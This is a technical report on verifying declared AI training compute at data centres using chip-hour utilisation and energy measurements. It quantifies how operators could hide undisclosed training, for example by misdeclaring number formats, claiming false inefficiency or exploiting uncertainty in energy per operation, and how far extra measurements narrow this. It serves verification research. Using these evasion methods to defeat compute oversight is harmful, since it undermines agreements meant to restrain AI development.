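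On this evidence, 40% is close to the best that large sites achieve, and the 50% that Baker and colleagues regard as common looks optimistic. But the leading companies seldom publish their utilisation, and the verifier needs to know the highest utilisation they can achieve. If the verifier assumed 20% because one developer reported it, an operator that achieved 40% could finish its declared training in half the expected chip-hours and use the other half for undisclosed training.

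### Why honest operators fall short

Failures account for much of the lost time. Beam's pretraining run restarted 103 times. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new training step and another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed. Some faults are especially awkward for a verifier because the chips have power but do nothing useful. When a network card failed, for example, the job sometimes hung until a timer stopped it. Repaired machines also had to pass a test of two hours or more that stressed the chips without training anything.

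Reflection AI fixed many of these problems before the last fifth of the run, and the productive share of time rose from 73% to 92%. Expected output per chip-hour can therefore change by a quarter within weeks, even at the same site and on the same job.

Large jobs also lose time to communication, because chips that share a model have to exchange results and some wait while others finish. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the overhead of these exchanges at about 10–15% on 64 chips. Splitting a model into four consecutive stages adds 15–25% idle time at the start and end of each batch of data. Placing a job on badly connected machines in a 512-chip cluster can slow it by a factor of two or three. Cooling also affects speed, and Meta noticed that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

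The other common limit is memory. A chip can only multiply numbers as fast as its memory supplies them, and some workloads do little arithmetic on each number they fetch. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports an MFU of 1.43% for training a recommendation model on six chips, and says low values are common for such models. Small language models can also have a low MFU. In *Neurograf v1* (2026), a model with 160 million parameters reached 12.4% on four H100s. MFU was highest for the middle sizes in that model family and fell again at 6 billion parameters.

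The "GPU utilisation" figure on an operator's monitoring screen isn't enough to verify declared compute. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that this figure can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip waiting for memory still counts as busy.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score and learns from the attempts that went well. Generating the attempts is inference, and only the learning step is training in the narrow sense. Reflection AI's jobs used up to 8,576 chips for inference and 1,920 for learning. Both kinds of work belong in the declaration, but the check needs to assume a different utilisation for each.

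The learning chips may spend long periods waiting for attempts to finish. *ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang et al., 2026) reports that in a test on eight chips, the learning chips were idle for 49.5% of each step under the standard schedule, and cites earlier work with idle shares of up to 81%. The paper's schedule, which starts processing each attempt as soon as its score arrives, completed 15 updates in the chip-hours that the standard schedule needed for 8, and its updates were mathematically the same as the standard schedule's.

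If a verifier had based its assumed MFU on the standard schedule, an operator that switched to the faster one could do its declared work in about half the credited hours. The test covered a single machine, so the gain at a large site may differ. Still, the expected MFU for reinforcement learning could quickly become outdated. It is also poorly known. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% in the main text of their article and 1–10% in the appendix.

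### Inference

A language model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and has to read its parameters from memory again for every token. Serving many users together lets them share each read of the parameters.

*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) expresses the limit as a formula:

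MFU ÷ memory-bandwidth utilisation = operations per byte in the workload ÷ operations per byte the chip can sustain

In its example, decoding for 64 requests at once involves about 11 operations per byte, while the chip (an H20, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market) can sustain 74. With the memory running at 80% of its maximum speed, MFU is only 12%, and this is not caused by a software fault. An H100 can sustain roughly 300 16-bit operations per byte, so its MFU could never exceed about 4% on a workload with 11 operations per byte.

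By contrast, *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), a paper on planning inference systems, uses fixed H100 MFU values of 45% for prefill and 30% for decode, drawn from published benchmarks. Decode values of 4% and 30% may both be reasonable, depending on the model and how many requests the operator processes together, but the verifier has to pick a value for a particular site.

Operators also give up throughput to answer quickly. Reflection AI ran a 16-bit version of Beam on eight chips and measured 211 output tokens per second per chip when each user received 50 tokens per second, but only 137 when each user received 100. Operations per token stayed the same, so the faster answers reduced the chip-hour ratio by about a third. Keeping spare chips running for busy periods or breakdowns reduces the ratio further, because those hours count as active.

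Suppose the example site spends half its chip-hours on inference, at a true MFU of 10%. It performs 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of inference in those 108 million chip-hours. A cautious verifier that assumes an MFU of 30% can account for only 36 million of those chip-hours. At a training MFU of 40%, the other 72 million could have supported a training run of 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly three times the inference the site performed. A site that mostly serves customers is therefore harder to clear of undisclosed training than one that mostly trains, even though its declared total compute is much smaller.

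### Number formats and counting rules

NVIDIA lists a maximum of 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100 with 8-bit numbers, about twice the 16-bit figure. The example site's declared 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 26% of the 16-bit maximum but only 13% of the 8-bit maximum.

An operator could exploit this by declaring the wrong format. At 40% utilisation, the declared job takes 140 million chip-hours in 16-bit and 70 million in 8-bit. An operator that ran the job in 8-bit but declared 16-bit would have 70 million chip-hours to spare, enough for another 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP of 8-bit work. The gain would probably be smaller, because shorter numbers do not speed up every part of a job equally. When Reflection AI served Beam on eight chips, the 8-bit version produced 1.5 times as many tokens per chip as the 16-bit version, and the 4-bit version produced 4.2 times as many.

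MFU can exceed 100% if it is calculated using the maximum for the wrong number format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that this can happen with its own figures, which measure training with 4-bit numbers against the chip's 16-bit maximum. A verifier that saw such a figure without knowing the format might suspect an inflated declaration or missing chips.

Many jobs mix formats, so no single published maximum applies to them. The 4-bit version of Beam, for instance, uses 4-bit numbers in only some of its layers and 16-bit numbers in most of the others. If 80% of a job's operations are in a format that runs four times as fast as 16-bit, and the rest are 16-bit, the combined maximum is

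1 ÷ (0.8 ÷ 4 + 0.2) = 2.5 times the 16-bit maximum.

To calculate this, the verifier needs to know the share of operations in each number format. Assuming the fastest format throughout would be safe against cheating but would make an honest 16-bit job look a quarter as efficient as it is.

The exact version of the chip matters too. For the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, Denain and Wu use 989 TFLOP/s for 16-bit work and 1,513 TFLOP/s for 8-bit work. The 8-bit figure is only 1.5 times the 16-bit one and matches the published maximum of a slower plug-in card, so the two figures probably come from different products. This affects only one model in their sample, but the same mix-up in a verifier's records would misstate the site's 8-bit capacity by almost a quarter.

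Chips sometimes cannot reach their published maximum speeds. *LLMQ* (2025) reports that a large matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's L40S reached about 270 of the advertised 362 TFLOP/s, while the same kind of test on a cheaper consumer chip reached 108% of the listed figure. Only some researchers correct for such limits. *Ragged Paged Attention* (2026), for example, reduces the maximum to what Google's chips can achieve with a given model design, which can halve the denominator and so double the reported MFU.

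Methods of counting operations also vary. For a model with 8 billion parameters and sequences of about 8,000 tokens, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* counts 57.9 billion FLOP per token, including 12.9 billion for attention. Reflection AI's method would leave out the attention operations, which are 22% of the total. Mixture-of-experts models, including Beam, use only some of their parameters for each token. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) counts the parameters in use, but uses the total if that number is unavailable. For a model that uses a tenth of its parameters at a time, counting them all would inflate the declared work almost tenfold. A verifier should therefore prescribe one way of counting, and recalculate any published MFU before using it as a benchmark.

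### Narrowing the expected value

The simplest way to choose an assumed MFU is to look at what similar jobs achieved on similar clusters. Baker and colleagues suggest using both public and private data. Private data would be especially useful because the leading companies publish so little. But if the operators being checked supply the data, they have a reason to report low values, since a low benchmark would later let them attribute more chip-hours to declared work than it actually used.

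Theoretical modelling depends less on what operators say. The verifier calculates how long a job must take given the chips' arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and network connections, as in the formula for decode. This can show that 40% is impossible for a certain workload, which protects an honest operator from an unreasonable standard. It is less good at predicting how close engineers will get to the limit. It also requires model details that the operator may want to keep secret.

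The third approach is to test the declared code on the trusted cluster, or on a sample of the operator's own machines with the verifier present. A short test may be enough to measure steady running, because in *Neurograf v1* utilisation stayed roughly constant through most of each run. However, a small test would not capture the efficiency losses that come with scale. Meta's MFU for Llama 3 fell from 43% to 41% when it doubled the number of chips from about 8,000 to 16,000, and a test on a few hundred chips would not reproduce the crashes of a month-long run. A test also measures only how well the operator's code runs, not whether the operator wrote it to be slow.

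Developers already make some of the necessary predictions. Before committing its full cluster, Reflection AI ran the final configuration at reduced scale and compared the time per step with its estimate. A verifier could ask the operator to submit such an estimate, or a hash of it, before the run begins. This would prevent the operator from later revising the estimate to match a slower run.

Whichever method it uses, the verifier can narrow the range further by doing the calculation for each job instead of the whole site:

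chip-hours accounted for = sum over jobs of [declared model FLOP ÷ (theoretical FLOP per chip-hour × assumed MFU for that type of job)]

The verifier can then subtract outages and test periods that other evidence confirms. For Beam's pretraining, it would compare the 21% figure for steady running with a benchmark for that kind of model on those chips, and check the restarts separately. It would need a reliable record of which chips ran which job, since an operator could otherwise move hours from an efficient job to an inefficient one.

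### False alarms and missed runs

Even after this work, some range of plausible values will remain. A verifier that chooses the top of the range will question many honest operators, and one that chooses the middle will miss hidden runs by the most efficient ones. The choice should depend partly on what happens next. If a gap only leads to a request for more records, a high assumed MFU is tolerable, but if it leads to sanctions, it isn't. (How large a gap should count as an alarm is a statistical question that nuclear inspectors have studied for decades.)

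Baker and colleagues propose technical help for inefficient sites, which would reduce false alarms. Operators might pay for this help because it would let them get more work out of the same chips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it would transfer technology, possibly to a rival state, but they think the concern is limited because training already commonly reaches 50% of the maximum possible efficiency.

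That reassurance is less convincing for sites like those at Reflection AI and xAI. Raising a site's average from 14% to 40% would increase its output as much as nearly tripling its chips. A state that signed an agreement to restrain its rival's AI development would be reluctant to give its rival that increase. The engineers would also need to see the operator's training code.

A less generous alternative is to let inefficient operators keep their low utilisation if they provide more evidence, such as finer power readings or more frequent re-runs. Operators could then choose between improving their code and accepting closer inspection. This would avoid the technology transfer, but it would put the heaviest burden on the least experienced operators, and the verifier would still have to find out whether the inefficiency was genuine.

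## Checking declared compute against energy

Chip-hours count a chip as active whether it is waiting for data or running an undeclared job, but electricity use might distinguish the two. An idle A100 tested by Kimpson and colleagues drew less than 100 W, while a busy H100 can draw 700 W. If the example site reached only 26% utilisation because its chips kept waiting for data, it should have used less electricity than a site that ran hidden training in the same gaps.

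Each operation switches circuits on the chip, which takes energy, so an operator cannot add hidden operations without adding to the total energy used. This also seems to help the verifier, but to convert a meter reading into a number of operations, the verifier must know the energy per operation, which depends on how the operator runs the work. Energy per operation is usually given in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. At 1 pJ per operation, one kilowatt-hour is enough for 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

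### Option B: from energy to hardware FLOP

Baker and colleagues call the energy version of compute accounting Option B. The verifier estimates how many operations the chips executed, then calculates how many of them the declaration explains:

hardware FLOP executed = power × operations per joule, added up over the period

hardware FLOP accounted for = declared model FLOP × (HFU ÷ MFU)

HFU ÷ MFU is the number of operations the chips execute for each one the job requires. In the earlier example of a chip that executes 400 operations for a job requiring 300, it is 1.33. Scher and Thiergart give an example with a ratio of 1.5, in which an operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP but its chips execute 1.5 × 10²⁵. Repeating the whole forward stage once explains a ratio of only 1.33, so this operator would have to repeat other work too.

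A cautious verifier assumes a low ratio, and the lowest possible is 1. If it allows 1.33 and the operator repeats nothing, the operator can hide work equal to a third of the declared amount, or 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a declaration of 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But assuming a ratio of 1 would leave honest training operators with operations they could not explain, unless the agreement also limited how much they may repeat. Inference is easier in this respect because it normally repeats nothing, so its ratio is already 1.

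Suppose meters show that the example site's 100,000 chips drew an average of 600 W each. Over 90 days, they used about 130 million kWh, or 4.7 × 10¹⁴ joules. If the verifier believes each operation uses 1.5 pJ, including a share of the chip's idle power, it concludes that the chips executed 3.1 × 10²⁶ hardware FLOP. At a ratio of 1.33 hardware FLOP per model FLOP, the declared 2.0 × 10²⁶ model FLOP account for 2.7 × 10²⁶ hardware FLOP and leave 4.4 × 10²⁵ unexplained. At a ratio of 1, 1.1 × 10²⁶ are unexplained.

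If each operation actually used 1.75 pJ, however, the chips executed only 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, and at a ratio of 1.33 there is no gap. A 17% error in the energy per operation can therefore create or remove a gap more than four times the EU's threshold.

Baker and colleagues thought it might be feasible to predict energy per operation with small errors for any given workload. The verifier would measure reference chips and account for temperature, cooling and wear. It would also assume that the operator maximizes speed within its power and cooling limits. They acknowledged that some honest operators don't maximize speed, for example when serving customers.

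Baker and colleagues also noticed a problem when a reading fits more than one workload. Suppose one server could have done either 100 FLOP of workload A or 200 of workload B, and another could have done either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator runs B on the first server and A on the second, for 400 FLOP in all. It then hides half of these operations by claiming 100 FLOP of A on the first and 100 of B on the second, and it has real results from both workloads to support the claim. Baker and colleagues would therefore accept only combinations of claims that use the servers efficiently.

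Published energy figures for training are little help in setting the expected value. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) notes that many estimates multiply a chip's maximum rated power by the chip-hours used in training. An energy ratio based on such a figure would only repeat the chip-hour ratio in different units. The paper instead fits a statistical model to measured power, which is closer to what a verifier would need.

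### Why energy per operation varies

Kimpson and colleagues start from the standard formula for the power that a chip uses to switch its circuits:

switching power = α × C × V² × f

Here *f* is the clock frequency, *V* is the supply voltage, *C* is the total electrical capacitance of the circuits, and α is the share of that capacitance that switches in each clock cycle. If the chip completes *N* operations per cycle, it performs *N* × *f* operations per second. Dividing the power by this rate gives

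energy per operation = α × C × V² ÷ N.

The clock frequency cancels out, but it still matters indirectly because chips need a higher voltage to run faster. The operator can influence every remaining term, and an electricity meter measures none of them.

**Number format.** Arithmetic on shorter numbers uses less circuitry and lets the chip complete more operations per cycle. When Kimpson and colleagues changed only the format on their A100, from 32-bit numbers down to 8-bit integers, the energy per operation changed by a factor of 13.5. Format also makes it harder to define one operation, because a 32-bit multiplication can be assembled from 16-bit operations. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) compared this method with direct 32-bit multiplication on NVIDIA's newer GB200. The direct method drew less power but took more than twice as long. For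 large matrices, the assembled version was about 40% more energy-efficient.

The size of the effect will differ between chip generations. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) measured about 46 W for a small 8-bit test on one of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and 16.75 W for the 4-bit equivalent. The older Hopper chip it tested drew about 55 W for 8-bit work and cannot do 4-bit arithmetic natively.

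The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the data values it processes, because a circuit uses energy when a bit changes from 0 to 1 or back. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a test in which an A100 multiplied two large matrices, first filled with fixed values and then with random ones. The random values raised average power by 67% and slowed the chip by about 4%, so each operation used roughly 74% more energy. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests bit changes as the cause, since each of the chip's 3,456 double-precision units receives 192 input bits, any of which may flip from one cycle to the next.

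*Supercharging Olmo-core* also cites experiments in which different data values changed power by nearly 40% without changing the running time. A chip-hour count would not show such a change. Kimpson and colleagues found a factor of 1.88 between the data patterns that took the least and the most energy to process.

**Memory traffic.** Moving a number from memory takes far more energy than multiplying it. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses values of 0.52 pJ for each 16-bit operation on an H100 and 11.68 pJ for each bit fetched from the chip's main memory, so fetching one 16-bit number takes as much energy as about 360 operations. Counting both arithmetic and memory traffic, a workload that performs 300 operations per byte would use about 0.8 pJ per operation. The decoding example from the chip-hour test, with 11 operations per byte, would use 9 pJ.

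Kimpson and colleagues found that memory traffic had an effect of only 4%, but they tested large matrix multiplications, which reuse each number many times after fetching it. They expect the effect to be substantially larger for work limited by memory. Their results may therefore understate the uncertainty at a site that mostly answers users' requests.

**Voltage.** Operators usually cannot set a chip's voltage directly. According to *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026), they can instead choose its clock frequency or cap its power, and the hardware adjusts the voltage to match. If they do neither, the chip runs as fast as its power and temperature limits allow. Kimpson and colleagues assume that voltage can vary by about 10% in either direction. Energy per operation depends on the square of the voltage, so it differs by a factor of (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5,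 between the lowest and highest voltages.

Lowering a chip's clock speed saves energy only up to a point. *GreenLLM* (2025) found that processing prompts took the least energy at about 0.95–1.05 GHz, on a chip with a maximum of 1.41 GHz. Below that range, total energy rises because the chip draws its fixed power for longer. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect across a whole system, where slowing one stage of a job can leave other chips waiting and drawing power. Both papers are about saving electricity, which is an ordinary reason for honest operators to change their clock speeds, so a verifier could not treat an unusual setting as a sign of cheating.

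### The energy balance

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much hidden work an operator could do if it exploited all of this freedom. They assume that the verifier has a perfect meter and knows the number of declared operations. The energy over the period is then

total energy = (declared operations × energy per declared operation) + (hidden operations × energy per hidden operation) + overhead.

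Overhead is the energy the equipment uses whether or not it computes, including idle power and cooling. The verifier knows only the total energy and the declared operations, and has a range of plausible values for everything else.

It can object only if the total is higher than honest work could explain. The highest honest total is the declared work at its highest plausible energy per operation, plus the highest plausible overhead. If the declared work actually cost less than that, the operator has spare energy for hidden work. It has the most to spare when the declared work and the overhead are both as cheap as possible:

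spare energy = declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) + (highest − lowest overhead)

Dividing the spare energy by the lowest energy per hidden operation gives the largest number of hidden operations that the energy allows.

The hidden work also needs machine time. It has the most time available if the declared work runs at the chip's theoretical maximum speed. The hidden work can then run for the rest of the period at its own maximum speed, which may be higher if it uses numbers with fewer bits.

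The hidden-compute bound, β, expresses the hidden operations as a fraction of what the machine could do over the whole period in the declared number format. The formulas for it use four other quantities:

- *h* is the declared operations as a fraction of that same maximum.
- *s* is the difference between the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, divided by the lowest energy per hidden operation.
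- *b* is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead power, divided by the product of the lowest energy per hidden operation and the chip's maximum speed in the declared format.
- γ is the chip's maximum speed in the hidden format, divided by its maximum speed in the declared format.

The two limits are

spare energy: β ≤ sh + b

spare machine time: β ≤ γ(1 − h)

and β is whichever is smaller. More declared work gives the operator more spare energy but less spare time. Since the operator decides how much work to declare, the verifier has to plan for the value of *h* that allows the most hiding. That is where the limits are equal:

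sh + b = γ(1 − h), so h* = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ)

Substituting h* into either limit gives the worst case:

β* = γ(s + b) ÷ (s + γ)

This holds as long as *b* is smaller than γ. If *b* is larger, the overhead alone supplies enough energy to fill the whole machine, and β* equals γ.

β* can be greater than 1 because it counts operations of any kind against a maximum in the declared format. If a chip runs 8-bit operations at twice the speed of 16-bit ones, for example, hidden 8-bit work that fills 60% of the period counts as 1.2 times the 16-bit maximum.

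### The A100 measurements

To get values for the formula, Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on an A100 in 60 combinations of five number formats, six data patterns and two levels of memory use. They chose matrix multiplication because the size of the matrices determines the exact number of operations. They repeated each multiplication for about 1.5 seconds and read the chip's built-in energy counter before and after. The 16-bit tests produced the range mentioned earlier, 1.10–2.19 pJ per operation, and they used that range for the declared work.

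To estimate the overhead, they measured the chip's power draw in several idle states and widened the result by the counter's assumed 5% error. This gave 59.8–101.0 W, a range 41.2 W wide.

To measure the energy used by hidden work, the researchers ran a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second period, added hidden work in steps, and measured how much the energy rose. They did not divide total energy by total operations because that would have attributed to each hidden operation some of the idle power that the chip would have drawn anyway. Each added 8-bit operation used at least 0.51 pJ, and each added 16-bit operation at least 0.76 pJ, at 95% confidence. Both figures are for multiplying zeros, the data that takes the least energy to process.

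For declared 16-bit work and hidden 8-bit work, the values are:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 W ÷ (0.51 × 10⁻¹² J × 312 × 10¹² per second) ≈ 0.26

γ = 624 ÷ 312 = 2

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

The energy reading therefore cannot rule out that the machine performed more hidden operations than it could have performed in total using 16-bit numbers. The worst case is when the declared work is 42% of the maximum. Hidden work running at twice the speed for the remaining 58% of the time gives the same 1.16. The table applies both limits at other levels of declared work.

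| Declared share of maximum (h) | Limit from spare energy | Limit from spare time | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 26% | 0.81 | 1.48 | 0.81 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The worst case for the verifier occurs at a utilisation close to that of a well-run training site. The operator of such a site wouldn't have to change its declared workload to hide as much undisclosed compute as possible.

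The formula probably overstates the risk in one respect, because the chip may not be able to combine the lowest overhead with the lowest energy per unit of both declared and hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested how much hidden work they could get past the energy check in practice. The most they hid was 0.41 of the machine's 16-bit maximum, at a declared share of about 22%, where the formula allows 0.72. So for a verifier that knows only the energy and the declared number format, the true worst case on this hardware is between 0.41 and 1.16.

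Using the published maximum speeds also favors the operator. In the paper's tests, the chip reached 247 trillion operations per second in 16-bit and 308 trillion in 8-bit, so γ was only 1.25, which lowers β* to 0.91. If the verifier could be sure that any hidden work used 16-bit numbers, γ would be 1, the energy per hidden operation would rise to 0.76 pJ, and β* would be 0.66.

None of these figures is low enough for energy to replace chip-hours. The limit from spare time is essentially the chip-hour test with an assumed utilisation of 100%, and a verifier can often justify a lower assumption. In the chip-hour test of the example site, declared work at 26% of the maximum and an assumed utilisation of 50% allowed a hidden run of up to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 0.24 of the site's maximum. With A100 figures and hidden work in 16-bit numbers, the energy limit at 26% is 0.55 of the maximum, so on this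 rough comparison the meter adds nothing to the chip-hour test.

### What more information achieves

Kimpson and colleagues then add information and assumptions cumulatively, one at a time. The last column converts their results to the example site by multiplying them by the site's theoretical maximum of 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The converted figures are only a guide to scale, because the site uses different chips and nobody has worked out the bound for a whole facility.

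| What the verifier knows or assumes | β* | Rough equivalent at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 8.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Energy per declared operation, from re-running the work at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the tested AI workloads | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| The chip was never in its coldest idle state | 0.059 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |

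Re-running the declared work on the verifier's own chips would replace the range of 1.10–2.19 pJ with a measurement. Some error would remain because no two chips are identical. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%. They assumed a somewhat larger error of 0.05 pJ per operation, which reduces *s* from 2.14 to 0.10 and β* to 0.34. If the verifier's chips came from a different manufacturer and the error were 0.2 pJ, β* would be about 0.54.

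This improvement depends on the clock speed. The verifier measures energy at its own clock speed, but the operator may have run the original job at a different speed and therefore a different voltage. In that case, the factor of about 1.5 remains. For example, work that uses 2.19 pJ per operation at the highest voltage would use 1.46 pJ at the lowest. Using that range in the formula gives a β* of about 1, barely better than before the re-run.

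Kimpson and colleagues suggest three ways to find out the clock speed. The chip could report it in a form the operator cannot fake, the site could lock its clocks under an agreed policy, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the radio emissions that a circuit produces at its clock frequency. They consider none of these methods ready to use, so the figure of 0.34 and those below it are estimates of what a future verifier could achieve.

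The next reduction, to 0.071, comes from assuming that the hidden work is useful. Multiplying zeros uses little energy but accomplishes nothing. To get a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, converted it to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text. The two versions they tested used at least 2.53 and 3.16 pJ per operation. With the lower figure in place of 0.51 pJ, the same spare energy is enough for only a fifth as many hidden operations.

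They don't claim that all useful work needs this much energy, and the assumption looks fragile. Running a trained layer on text is closer to inference than to training, and the verifier mainly wants to exclude training. An operator could also look for hidden work that uses less energy. More tests, especially of training jobs written to save energy, could show whether 2.53 pJ is close to a real minimum.

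The final step narrows the range of possible overhead. The lowest idle reading came from a cold chip that had not yet loaded a program, and a chip that works throughout the period cannot be in that state. Excluding such readings reduces the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 W and β* to 0.059. Overhead accounts for about 70% of the remaining uncertainty. Measuring it directly with a trusted instrument could reduce β* to 0.030.

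At the example site, hidden runs of 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP correspond to β values of 0.13 and 0.013. The energy check could therefore rule out the larger run but not the smaller one, even if every assumption holds. Without the assumption about how much energy hidden work uses, it could not rule out either run.

### What nobody has tested

All these measurements come from one chip model in one computing cluster. The formula should apply to other chips, but its inputs will change. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured about 7,700 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers on a Blackwell chip, twice the 8-bit speed. If 8-bit is also about twice as fast as 16-bit, γ would be about 4 for hidden 4-bit work. With the other A100 values unchanged, β* would be 1.56.

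Kimpson and colleagues argue that a hidden training run would probably use 16-bit numbers, since 8-bit integers are impractical for training a leading model. Other short formats may become practical, however, because developers are already experimenting with 4-bit training.

Kimpson and colleagues could not control the cluster's clock either, and during the main tests it stayed within 3% of its average. Their figure of 1.16 therefore leaves out most of the effect of voltage, which a real operator could exploit. If the upper end of the declared range rose by a factor of 1.5, β* would be about 1.45. The 1.16 figure may be too low for an operator that sets its own clocks, although they present it as a worst case.

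They also relied on the chip's own counter, and an external meter would add its own uncertainty. With all the assumptions in the last row of the table, an extra 10 W of uncertainty per chip, less than 1.5% of an H100's maximum power, would raise β* from 0.059 to 0.071.

Declaring compute in model FLOP would introduce another error, because the energy balance depends on hardware FLOP. Re-running the job would show how many operations it repeated, but only if the verifier used the operator's original code and settings.

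The formula uses only total energy, so it ignores how power varied during the period. Kimpson and colleagues think a verifier could learn more from those variations, since real chips cannot change their power use arbitrarily fast. Combining energy with working time and measuring radio emissions or heat should also help.

### Estimating FLOP on cooperative hardware

Energy gives much better estimates when nobody is trying to defeat the check. One researcher trained small language models on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer for hobbyists and small devices, and tried to work out the FLOP from power and memory readings. The basic calculation was

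estimated FLOP = (energy above idle − energy for moving data − other overhead) ÷ energy per FLOP.

The researcher found the constants by fitting the formula to 14 training jobs with known FLOP, then used it to predict the FLOP of another seven. Across 200 random divisions of the same 21 jobs, the average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the divisions the estimate for at least one job was wrong by more than 10%.

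A larger experiment tested 88 different training jobs with 16-bit numbers on two linked V100s, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip. The median error was 15.1% when the formula used power, memory activity and traffic between the chips. It fell to 12.9% with power alone, so the extra readings made the estimates slightly worse. A small neural network that used all the readings and the job's duration had a median error of 10.4%.

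These errors are far smaller than the A100 results might suggest, but the conditions were much easier. The test jobs ran on the same chips as the calibration jobs, with the same number format and similar data. Each chip had to be busy at least 80% of the time on average. The estimator also measured only one job at a time, with no hidden work mixed in.

When the researcher designed V100 jobs to mislead the estimator, the most effective approach raised the median error to about 25%. In the worst case, the estimate was 41% too low. The neural network was the most accurate method on ordinary jobs but also the easiest to mislead. Capping the chips' power did not change the error, which is hard to reconcile with the effect of voltage unless the caps barely changed the voltage. A determined operator might mislead the estimator more, because the researcher who attacked it had also built it and excluded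 attacks that more than doubled the chip-hours.

Even the cooperative results are barely accurate enough for a large site. A 10% error on the 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP that the example site performs at 40% utilisation is 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold but three times the EU's. Random errors would partly cancel out over many jobs, but errors that the operator caused deliberately would all be in the same direction and add up.

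## Recognising deliberately inefficient designs

An operator may waste computation on purpose, or falsely claim to. Both produce a low ratio, but only in the second case are chips free for undeclared work. A site may also be as efficient as its declared purpose requires and still have equipment that exceeds that purpose. For example, a site declared for inference may have fast links between thousands of chips, which large training runs need and inference doesn't.

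### Different sites with the same ratios

In this example, each of five sites has 1,000 chip-hours. An efficient operator gets one unit of training work from each chip-hour, and a chip draws 600 W when working and 100 W when idle. For inference, the verifier expects 0.25 units per chip-hour and a draw of 400 W.

| Site | Declared work | Energy | Work per chip-hour | Work per kWh | Undeclared work |
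|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient training | 1,000 | 600 kWh | 1.00 | 1.67 | None |
| Claims waste but runs well | 700 | 600 kWh | 0.70 | 1.17 | 300 |
| Leaves chips idle | 700 | 450 kWh | 0.70 | 1.56 | None |
| Repeats operations needlessly | 700 | 600 kWh | 0.70 | 1.17 | None |
| Inference on training-grade equipment | 250 | 400 kWh | 0.25 | 0.63 | None |

The operator that only claims to waste chip-hours finishes its declared work in 700 and can use the other 300 for something else. On the example site, 30% of the chip-hours would be enough for about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just short of California's threshold. An operator that really wastes 30% loses that capacity, as if it had switched off 30,000 of its 100,000 chips.

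The chip-hour ratio is 0.70 in all three cases. The energy ratio could reveal idle chips, but only if the verifier knows the energy per operation precisely. On the A100, that figure varied by a factor of two for 16-bit work, a wider spread than that between 450 and 600 kWh. Needless repetition and a hidden job both keep the chips busy and use electricity, so neither ratio can distinguish between them.

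Kimpson and colleagues used the energy version of claimed waste to hide up to 41% of an A100's 16-bit capacity from the energy check. They compared pairs of runs with the same declared work and the same total energy. The declared work in one run used data that took a lot of energy to process, while in the other it used data that took little, and hidden operations consumed the difference.

The inference site has exactly the ratios that the verifier expects. The ratios only measure how the chips were used, so they don't capture how the site's fast links affect what the chips could do.

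If the verifier sets its expected value while an operator is really wasting 30% of its capacity, the operator can later stop the waste and use the freed hours without lowering the ratio. Honest but unusual work can also weaken a monitor. In Kimpson's experiment with a current probe, the recordings that defined normal work lacked one permitted type of job that was present in the recordings used to set the alarm level. The monitor then stopped flagging hidden training, and nothing else indicated the fault.

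### What a disguise might cost

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) lists deliberately inefficient algorithms among the ways a cloud customer might hide training. It notes that the more a customer disguises its work, the more efficiency it loses.

Scher and Thiergart give a rough figure for this loss. They consider classifying work by hardware utilisation, which often differs between training and inference. They think an operator could probably defeat this at a medium cost, such as making training 20% more expensive, and that a state could afford it. The 20% is a judgement, not a measurement, and they offer no experiment or calculation to support it. (Against a monitor of power patterns, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* found that one disguise needed 93–267% more compute in small-scale training.)

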